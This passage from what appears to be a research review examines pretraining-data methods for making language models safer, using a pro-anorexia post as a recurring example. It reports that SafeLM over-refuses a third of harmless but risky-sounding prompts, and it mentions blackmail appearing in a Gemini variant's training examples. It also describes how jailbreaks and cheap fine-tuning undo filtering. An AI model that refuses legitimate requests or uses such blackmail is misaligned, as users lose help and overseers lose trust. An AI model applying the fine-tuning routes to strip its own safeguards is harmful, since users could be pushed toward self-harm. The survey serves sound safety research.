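| All pages, unmodified | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Tags added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Moral education made the smallest difference by the paper's own figures, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. The tags, presumably together with the steering they allow, cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half. They also had to be present from pretraining, since about 30% of attacks succeeded when the tags were introduced only in fine-tuning. Each step was added on top of the earlier ones, so its share of the improvement might change in a different order.

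Before the maths training, nearly all attacks failed against every model. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% therefore measures how well refusals survive later training. Their survival matters a lot for models that customers can fine-tune, and less for a chatbot that nobody outside the company can modify. General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unmodified data and 42.9% with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education.

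The paper contradicts itself on over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section finds none on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Minder and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, on other harmless prompts that sound risky, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own small models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they gave SafeLM's pretrained version their own post-training, its refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Much of the difference in refusals therefore probably comes from SafeLM's original post-training. Refusing a third of such prompts would be a serious fault in a model that people recovering from an eating disorder might use, since their questions often resemble dangerous ones.

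### Where rewriting fails

Rewriting a page keeps its facts, which is a weakness when the facts themselves are dangerous. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. In that world, text that starts with a drug and gives its side effect counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, while text that starts with an injury and gives a drug that causes it counts as harmful.

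The team trained 135-million-parameter models on several versions of the data and taught them all to refuse harmful questions. It then attacked each model in two ways, by supplying the first word of its answer and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

| Treatment of harmful texts | Attacks that supply the first word | Attacks after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to call the effect dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
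| Deleted, with safety verdicts added elsewhere | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deletion failed because the models could work out the harmful direction from the harmless one. Rewriting did even worse, presumably because a warning that names both the drug and the injury teaches the same link as the original. Deleting every mention of harmful effects stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

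This is a strong argument against rewriting a weapons protocol. It applies much less to the diet post, because its harm is in the attitude, which a rewriter can change. The templates in the artificial world were also cruder than SafeWeb's prompts.

The verdicts in the last row are another form of labelling. After every 100 words or so, a small safety classifier adds "safe" or "unsafe", with a category if the passage is unsafe, followed by a signal to stop writing. A model trained on such text learns to check its own output as it writes. Li and colleagues also tried this on real web text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which resisted attacks on its prompts better than SafeLM did. The diet post would receive about six verdicts. If the classifier mistook the post's friendly sentences for harmless advice, the model would learn to label praise of starvation as safe, which seems worse than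 having no label.

### Masking single tokens

Tagging and rewriting apply to whole passages or pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead decided token by token what a model may learn. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to be tested for dangerous skills, and they tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

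They labelled the tokens as follows:

1. They ran sample documents through Google's Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features. With help from Claude, they identified about 600 features that respond to medical text.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far above their average, by four standard deviations.
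3. They also marked any neighbouring token to which a medical feature responded at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens with these labels and ran it over the corpus. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

There are two ways to treat a flagged token. Masking changes the quantity that pretraining lowers to

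L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged token as context but never practises producing it. Removal goes further and also replaces the token with a blank, so the model never reads it.

Removal worked better. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole medical documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

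The 7,000-fold figure is for how slowly the model learns medicine during pretraining. Teaching it medicine afterwards is much easier. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, and compared them with a model that had learned medicine and then been made to unlearn it with RMU, a leading unlearning method. Matching the unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after removal as after RMU, three times as many after masking, and one and a half times as many after document deletion.

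Models trained with removal also learned to refuse health questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because such a model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. They do not expect the same mechanism to work for toxic text, because its words also occur in harmless contexts.

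The diet post fits that description. "Eat", "weight" and "discipline" appear on many ordinary pages, so masking them in one post would not make them unfamiliar. Masking every admiring sentence would remove most of the post, which is close to deleting it. The method looks more useful for a forum thread in which one cruel reply follows fifty kind ones, since a developer could mask the cruel reply and keep the rest. It also would not need special features for self-harm, because classifiers trained on sentence or document labels did almost as well as those trained on token labels. But nobody seems to have tried it on self-harm text.

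### Adding a comment to the page

Minder and colleagues leave the harmful text intact and insert a short comment. In their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a language model writes the comment as a first-person reflection, guided by a "constitution" of 35 principles. Midway through the diet post, it might write that it would not praise hunger as strength, because that could push a vulnerable reader toward illness. The program hides the reflection when the model being trained predicts the words after it, so that model learns the rest of the post as if nothing had interrupted it.

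The same special marker precedes each reflection in pretraining and the assistant's answers in post-training. The aim is for the assistant to take on the character expressed in those reflections, instead of a mixture of voices from the web.

The team added reflections to every document that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' scale, and to an equal amount of lower-scoring text so that they would not appear only beside harmful material. In all, 51.4 million documents received reflections, about 10% of the total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

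The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The plain model trained on all the documents, with no comments added. The filtered model learned nothing from documents that scored 3 or more. Both received the same post-training as the annotated models.

| Measure | Plain | Filtered | Annotated from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, 1.7 billion parameters | 26% | 30% | 37% |
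| Constitution test, 3 billion parameters | 55.2% | Below 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Agreement with the constitution's priorities, 3 billion parameters | 28–32% | 28–32% | 65% and 75% |

The constitution test has 678 questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The last row compares how a model ranks pairs of values, such as truthfulness and creativity, with the order that the constitution implies. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 16 values in the ranking, none of the models differs significantly from that. (The two figures for annotation come from two versions, one of which repeated the reflections at the end of pretraining.)

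On a separate set of moral dilemmas, the annotated 3-billion-parameter model chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the plain one. Filtering brought no such improvement. At 1.7 billion parameters, annotation improved the result by only 2.2 points.

A better filter might still help. According to the audit of the classifier's scores, most of the documents left out of the filtered model's training data were harmless. When a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that early results from the smaller models lacked error bars, Minder and colleagues replied that some of the intervals overlapped and that the filtered model was not significantly safer than the plain one.

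In one variation, a small model learned from the reflections but not from the harmful documents around them, and its score on the constitution test fell to near the plain model's. This suggests that the reflections work best when the model also learns from the harmful documents they comment on, although differences at this model size are small.

The gains depend heavily on post-training. The success rate of attacks on one annotated model rose from 12% to 39% when ordinary answers replaced those in the reflective voice. Further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. This is in tension with Maini and colleagues' finding that changes to pretraining help refusals survive. Mixing 5% of safety examples into the chemistry lessons brought the rate back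 to about 2% and takes much less work than rebuilding a corpus.

### When to begin

Maini and colleagues used their changed data from the start of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is necessary. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe pages. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

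The best point in pretraining to introduce the changes depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models whose changes began at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After maths fine-tuning, starting at 0% or 20% did best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn to connect the tag with harmful text. But SafeBeam was better at resisting attacks that use optimised strings of characters when the changes began later.

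Starting earlier also increases the total amount of rewritten text, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

Minder and colleagues similarly found that reflections added only in the last stage of pretraining protected against attacks at least as well as those added from the start, but barely changed the model's choices in moral dilemmas. A developer who mainly wants reliable refusals could therefore add this material late and reuse an existing pretrained model. Changing how a model talks about starvation in general may require starting early, though neither team measured that.

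### Costs and mistakes

Adding tags takes almost no computing once a classifier has scored the corpus, but writing new text takes a lot. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 processor-hours to generate the reflections, twice the 6,300 it took to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The reflections' share of the computing falls as models grow, because a developer generates them only once. Training a model 100 times larger on the same corpus would take roughly 630,000 hours, and the reflections would add about 2%. Generating SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computing as one of Sam and colleagues' training runs, not counting processing the original pages.

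The writing model also makes mistakes. Minder and colleagues had another language model judge a sample of reflections, and the judge rejected about 9% of those on the most harmful documents. The judge agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. SafeWeb's rewriter was the same Llama model that, when scoring pages, had misread a student's motorised sunglasses as a suggestion of self-harm, so it is unlikely to explain a page's dangers well.

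All the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The results on moral dilemmas changed so much between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters that it would be unwise to extrapolate them to a model hundreds of times larger. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly criticises earlier work that trained models on documents about AI behaviour for not testing frontier models or checking whether the effects last through the post-training that teaches models to reason.

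Every method here also relies on a classifier to find the harmful text. A false alarm does more damage under some methods than others. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a guide to recovering from anorexia:

| Method | What happens to the guide |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The model never learns from it |
| Tags | The model learns it, but SafeBeam may steer away from similar advice |
| Rewriting | A smaller model's version replaces it, perhaps with errors |
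| Masking | The model does not learn to produce the flagged parts |
| Reflections | The model learns it along with an unnecessary comment |

A developer who uses reflections can therefore set a low threshold and flag far more pages than it would be willing to delete. Minder and colleagues' threshold of 3 still missed a good deal of harmful text. If the diet post scored a 2, it would get a reflection only if it fell in the random sample of lower-scoring text, a chance of about 6%. Maini and colleagues would rewrite it, because they rewrite anything that scores 1 or more. If it scored 0, it would enter both corpora unchanged and count as safe.

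## What filtering changes in the trained model

Developers filter out harmful pages because they expect a model trained without them to write less harmful text. Experiments partly support this. Removing technical documents can leave a model without the knowledge they contain. Removing abusive pages makes a model less abusive by default, but also worse at recognising abuse. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of removing pages that encourage self-harm.

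### What models write after a harmful opening

Mendu and colleagues measured how readily models continue harmful web text, in a test they call HAVOC. They took 10,376 snippets from the pages GPT-4o had labelled, and a language model cut each one where the continuation was most likely to turn toxic. Six pretrained models from Google, Meta and Mistral, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then continued each opening for 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled the results. The six models had not been through the post-training that teaches refusals.

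On average, 26.76% of the results were toxic, but the rate depended heavily on the opening.

| Harm | Safe opening | Topical opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.0% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| Ideological | 1.8% | 13.7% | 60.5% |
| Sexual | 1.4% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Illegal activities | 2.0% | 10.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-inflicted | 2.5% | 14.8% | 72.0% |
| Any harm | 9.6% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

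(The paper's definition of the middle column also includes safe openings, but the averages only add up if it covers topical ones alone.)

The figures in the bottom row imply that about a quarter of the openings were toxic. Few people begin a conversation that way, so the overall rate of 27% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Of the five harms in the table, self-inflicted harm has the highest rates for both safe and topical openings. About one in seven passages that began by merely discussing self-harm, as a recovery guide does, was labelled as promoting it. The true rate may be lower, because GPT-4o's precision for this harm was only 0.59 on the experts' test pages.

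The figures for toxic openings probably exaggerate how much toxicity the models added. GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together, so a harmless continuation could still be labelled toxic because of the opening. A model had to change the direction of the passage to avoid that label. In one example from the paper, the opening recommends faking a pregnancy to frighten a man, and the model continues with a warning about the damage this could do. GPT-4o labelled the combined text topical rather than toxic.

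HAVOC also cannot isolate the effect of harmful training pages, because all six models were trained on large web corpora and none had a counterpart trained on a cleaned version. Pretrained models learn to continue a text in the same vein, so a toxic opening can itself lead to a toxic continuation. Mendu and colleagues found similar rates across the six models and took this as a sign that cleaner data could help. That may be true, but the rates would also be similar if the developers had used similar data, or if the training data hardly mattered. The team left training on filtered data to future work.

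### Experiments that change the data

To measure the effects of harmful pages, researchers have to train several models that differ only in their data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did this with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an unusual scale at the time. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have varied the data so systematically.

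*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* took C4 without its word-list rule, scored each page with Perspective API, and removed the pages above a chosen toxicity score. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The models best at identifying it were trained on data with the least toxic pages removed.

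Filtering also affected ordinary question answering:

| Pages removed from C4 | Data left | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Having less text could explain some of the decline but not all of it, because a quality filter that left only 73% of C4 raised the same average by 1.2. Longpre and colleagues found that pages with high toxicity scores were better written, on average, than pages with low ones, so their toxicity filter was removing some good prose. The quality filter improved most test scores but made the models more likely to produce toxic text.

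In another set of experiments, researchers removed whole sources from the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 collections. Removing the books reduced the models' toxic output by 6.2%. Removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the data, increased it by 4.2%. Adding calm, factual text might therefore help about as much as removing hostile text, although each result comes from one model and could partly be noise.

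The choice of measure makes a big difference here too. A model trained on the whole Pile wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 45.4% of harmless openings. That sounds alarming, but a 2.4% chance of toxicity on each attempt would be enough to produce it:

1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁵ ≈ 0.46

HAVOC used one continuation per model and opening, so its percentages are not comparable with this one.

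The experiment used Perspective to score both the training pages and the models' output, so it shows that removing high-scoring text leads to lower-scoring output. A model that imitated a polite blog post praising eating very little would probably also have scored low.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards. Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes as the model reads. If *v* is that direction and *h* the activity, a developer can steer the model away from toxicity while it writes by replacing *h* with

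h′ = h − αv

where α is the strength of the steering. But a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. For another concept with direction *w*, the steering changes its strength by α(v · w). If *v* and *w* overlap a lot, suppressing toxicity also disrupts the other concept. Li and colleagues measured this with an entanglement score, the largest overlap between a concept's direction and any other:

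E(v) = max |v · w|, taken over all other concepts

In a toy model that represented 12 features in only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with other features, and the overlap shrank as the feature became more common. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, making it hard to suppress without affecting them.

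Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo on the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They trained each version twice. As the share of 4chan text rose, the pretrained models became steadily more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. When steered away from toxic output, the models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than the steered model trained on C4 alone, though beyond a certain share, adding more 4chan text increased toxicity again. They report that combining 4chan text with steering gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than several other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning.

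The differences inside the models were fairly small. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the one trained on none. The gain was larger in the parts of the model where the classifiers were most accurate, which are the parts that steering uses.

Li and colleagues call their results a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, which seems too strong. They treated C4 as clean, yet GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of its pages toxic, so even their 0% model was trained on a good deal of harmful text. They describe 25% toxic data as exaggerated and do not recommend it. The benefit also depends on steering, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off, leaving the more toxic pretrained model.

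The result fits Maini and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests. A model apparently needs some exposure to abusive text to learn what to avoid, but that exposure doesn't necessarily have to come from unlabelled 4chan threads. Criticism, news reports and annotated examples might work equally well.

### Removing knowledge

Filtering works much better when the target is specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark whose subjects include virology and bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the paper used two harder versions. One left out every question that three other language models had answered correctly from the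 answer choices alone. The other had the model rate each answer separately, so that it could not compare them.

The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first version but kept some ability. On the second version, they did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on general tests such as common-sense reasoning and school subjects outside biology.

They then tried to teach the missing material back to the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the subject. The filtered models resisted this training much longer than models with safeguards added after training, and most such safeguards fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The Wikipedia fine-tuning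 made no difference to the filtered models, presumably because filtering had left no hidden knowledge to uncover.

Filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on biology papers when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer removed. Circuit breaking helped against supplied abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

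This weakness could even be useful to a company that controls access to its model. The company could train the model without the dangerous papers and then give approved biologists a database of them.

The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write misleading versions of the papers and added these to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to guess better.

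Anthropic's results were more modest. When Chen and colleagues replaced weapons-related documents with an equal amount of other text, accuracy on a test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general tests of knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. However, the unfiltered model was less than nine points above guessing, so its scores had little room to fall.

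Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of its effect on the trained model. Of their classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest on artificial test documents, with an F1 of 0.96. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

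### How long the effect lasts

Researchers have also tested how well filtering holds up in models trained on biological sequences instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data for ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing parts of a protein, much as a language model learns to predict words. They tested models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

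The models trained on filtered data did worse on three tasks involving viral proteins, including predicting the effects of mutations, but kept most of their ability with other proteins. The loss was greatest for viruses that infect humans, and it grew with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text and also found that the loss grew with model size.

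In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), fine-tuning on the viral families missing from the training data restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which published the research, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That justification looks weak for this kind of model, since the effect of filtering can be reversed for so little money.

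*Deep Ignorance*'s models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, while $80 of retraining was enough here. The difference probably comes from the data rather than computing power. The *Deep Ignorance* attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $80 at typical rental prices. But Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on sequences from the same families that they had removed, and viral sequences are easy to get from public databases. The biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* taught the facts on the test less directly. *Deep Ignorance* also argues that getting good data would be the main obstacle for a real attacker. The benchmark and documents it used had together cost over $200,000 to make.

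An attacker who wanted a model to encourage self-harm would not have this problem. A few hundred posts in the right tone would probably be enough, and another language model could write them.

### Why encouragement may be harder to remove

*Deep Ignorance* compared its success with the poorer results of filtering toxic text. It ran its own attacks on the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, and the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered one. The models also produced harmful answers when prompts contained several examples of such answers. This fits the paper's suggestion that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a propensity, though no experiment has yet compared the two with the same models and the same filter.

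Encouragement of self-harm looks much more like a propensity. If a laboratory technique appears in 50 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, the five that remain may be too few for a model to learn the technique reliably. GPT-4o's labels suggest that 1.5 million pages in C4 praise starvation or something similar, and the same filter would leave 150,000 of them.

Even a filter that removed every harmful page might not stop a model from producing harmful text. A model can learn to write admiringly about self-denial from pages about athletes and monks, learn facts about fasting from medical pages, and combine the two into a harmful diet post. It doesn't need any particular page to do this, whereas it might need a specific paper to explain an unusual technique.

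Work on post-training data also suggests that behaviour can survive the removal of its most obvious sources. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini trained on example answers: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in an artificial scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not get rid of the date confusion or the blackmail, but having a different model write the answers did. The researchers still do not know which features of the remaining examples carried the traits.

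Those examples came from another language model, and such text may transfer that model's behavior in ways that web pages do not, so the comparison with pretraining is loose. It still suggests that replacing bad examples with good ones can work when only deleting the bad ones does not.

There is still a reasonable case that deleting pages would help. A pretrained model roughly reproduces the proportions in its corpus. Let *p* be the chance that a passage turns harmful after a certain kind of opening. Suppose that a filter removes a share *r* of the harmful pages with such openings and a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the model matched its corpus exactly, the new chance *p*′ would satisfy

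p′ / (1 − p′) = [(1 − r) / (1 − f)] × p / (1 − p)

HAVOC's rates for self-inflicted harm can serve as starting values, and 73% is a rough estimate of HarmFormer's true recall. The 30% is only an assumption.

| Filter | After a topical opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 72% |
| Removes 73% of harmful pages | 4.5% | 41% |
| Also removes 30% of similar harmless pages | 6.3% | 50% |

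On these assumptions, filtering would help a lot when the opening only discusses self-harm, and much less when it already promotes it. Losing recovery guides would cancel some of the benefit. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the calculation ignores what the model could learn from other pages.

The first column is arguably more important for self-harm. A safeguard against weapons has to withstand determined people with time and money, but the person most at risk from a model that praises starvation may be an ordinary user who mentions skipping meals and gets approval. Resistance to retraining does little for that user. They need the model to respond well by default, which depends heavily on post-training as well as on the corpus.

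**No published study appears to have tested directly whether filtering reduces encouragement of self-harm.** Such a test would train two otherwise identical models, one with pages that encourage self-harm and one without, and compare what they write on the subject. The models in HAVOC's self-inflicted row were all trained on unfiltered or partly filtered web text. Longpre et al. and Li et al. used Perspective's definition of toxicity, which mainly concerns insults, threats and obscenity. Maini et al.'s scale includes self-harm, but their main results combine it with other harms.

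Such an experiment would be affordable. Minder and colleagues needed 6,300 processor-hours to train a 3-billion-parameter model, so training two would take about 12,600. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of random pages, would show how much of any change came from losing text. The researchers would have to keep the topical pages and test the models both before and after post-training. They should also check whether the filtered model could still recognise a pro-anorexia post and give sensible advice to the person who wrote it, since Longpre and colleagues' results suggest it might not.

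### Poor text and harmful text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the tokens.

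For small models or short training runs, filtered text was better. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and had gone through the data enough times, the unfiltered sample gave the best predictions. A billion-parameter model trained on it reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37. (Loss is the quantity that pretraining lowers, here averaged over tokens.)

Mohri and colleagues also added documents of random letters, and real web pages with their words in random order, to the training data. Small models performed worse, while larger ones caught up and eventually performed better with most of the shuffled pages than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that the two are connected.

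They explain this with a simplified model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once, some useful and some not. If the model has room for only *r* independent patterns and the tasks require ρ, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

where each σ² measures the importance of a pattern, in descending order. With too little room, the model has to leave some patterns out, and learning junk may crowd out something useful. When *r* is at least ρ, the sum disappears, and the junk costs nothing.

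Mohri and colleagues project that training on the unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to give better results than training on a filtered one at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast for 2030. The projection extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be well off. Until training runs reach the scale where unfiltered data does better, quality filters remain useful to nearly everyone.

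Even if the projection is right, harmful pages may still be unsafe to train on. The study measured how well models predict three collections of ordinary text and how they perform on some standard tests of knowledge and common sense, but it did not check what they write about self-harm. A model that predicts pro-anorexia posts accurately would pass all of these evaluations, and being able to predict such posts is close to being able to write them.

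In the simplified model used to explain why large models tolerate junk, a system with enough room keeps the bad tasks separate from the good ones but still learns them. This is harmless for random letters, since users don't ask for them. But a large language model that stored the habits of a pro-anorexia forum in the same way could reproduce them when a user wrote like a member.

Mohri and colleagues also say that extra computing would not fix the problem of text that looks normal but teaches the wrong thing. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They argue that such text is rare, and checked this by searching Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to one.

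A post that praises starvation seems much closer to the Copenhagen example than to shuffled words, because it is fluent text that reaches a bad conclusion. The balance of good to bad pages on the web also looks far worse for self-harm than for astronomy. GPT-4o labelled 0.9% of raw Common Crawl pages as promoting self-inflicted harm and only 0.4% as discussing it without promoting it. Some of those labels are wrong, but errors would have to be very common for the true ratio to be 12 to one in favour of the good pages rather than about two to one against them.

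If developers relax their quality filters as computing gets cheaper, they will take in many more harmful pages along with the useful ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that FineWeb's filters keep 27% of the toxic self-harm pages in the raw crawl. Dropping those filters would nearly quadruple the number of these pages in the corpus, even though their share of it would fall from 1.6% to 0.9%. A separate harm filter would then have to handle all of them.
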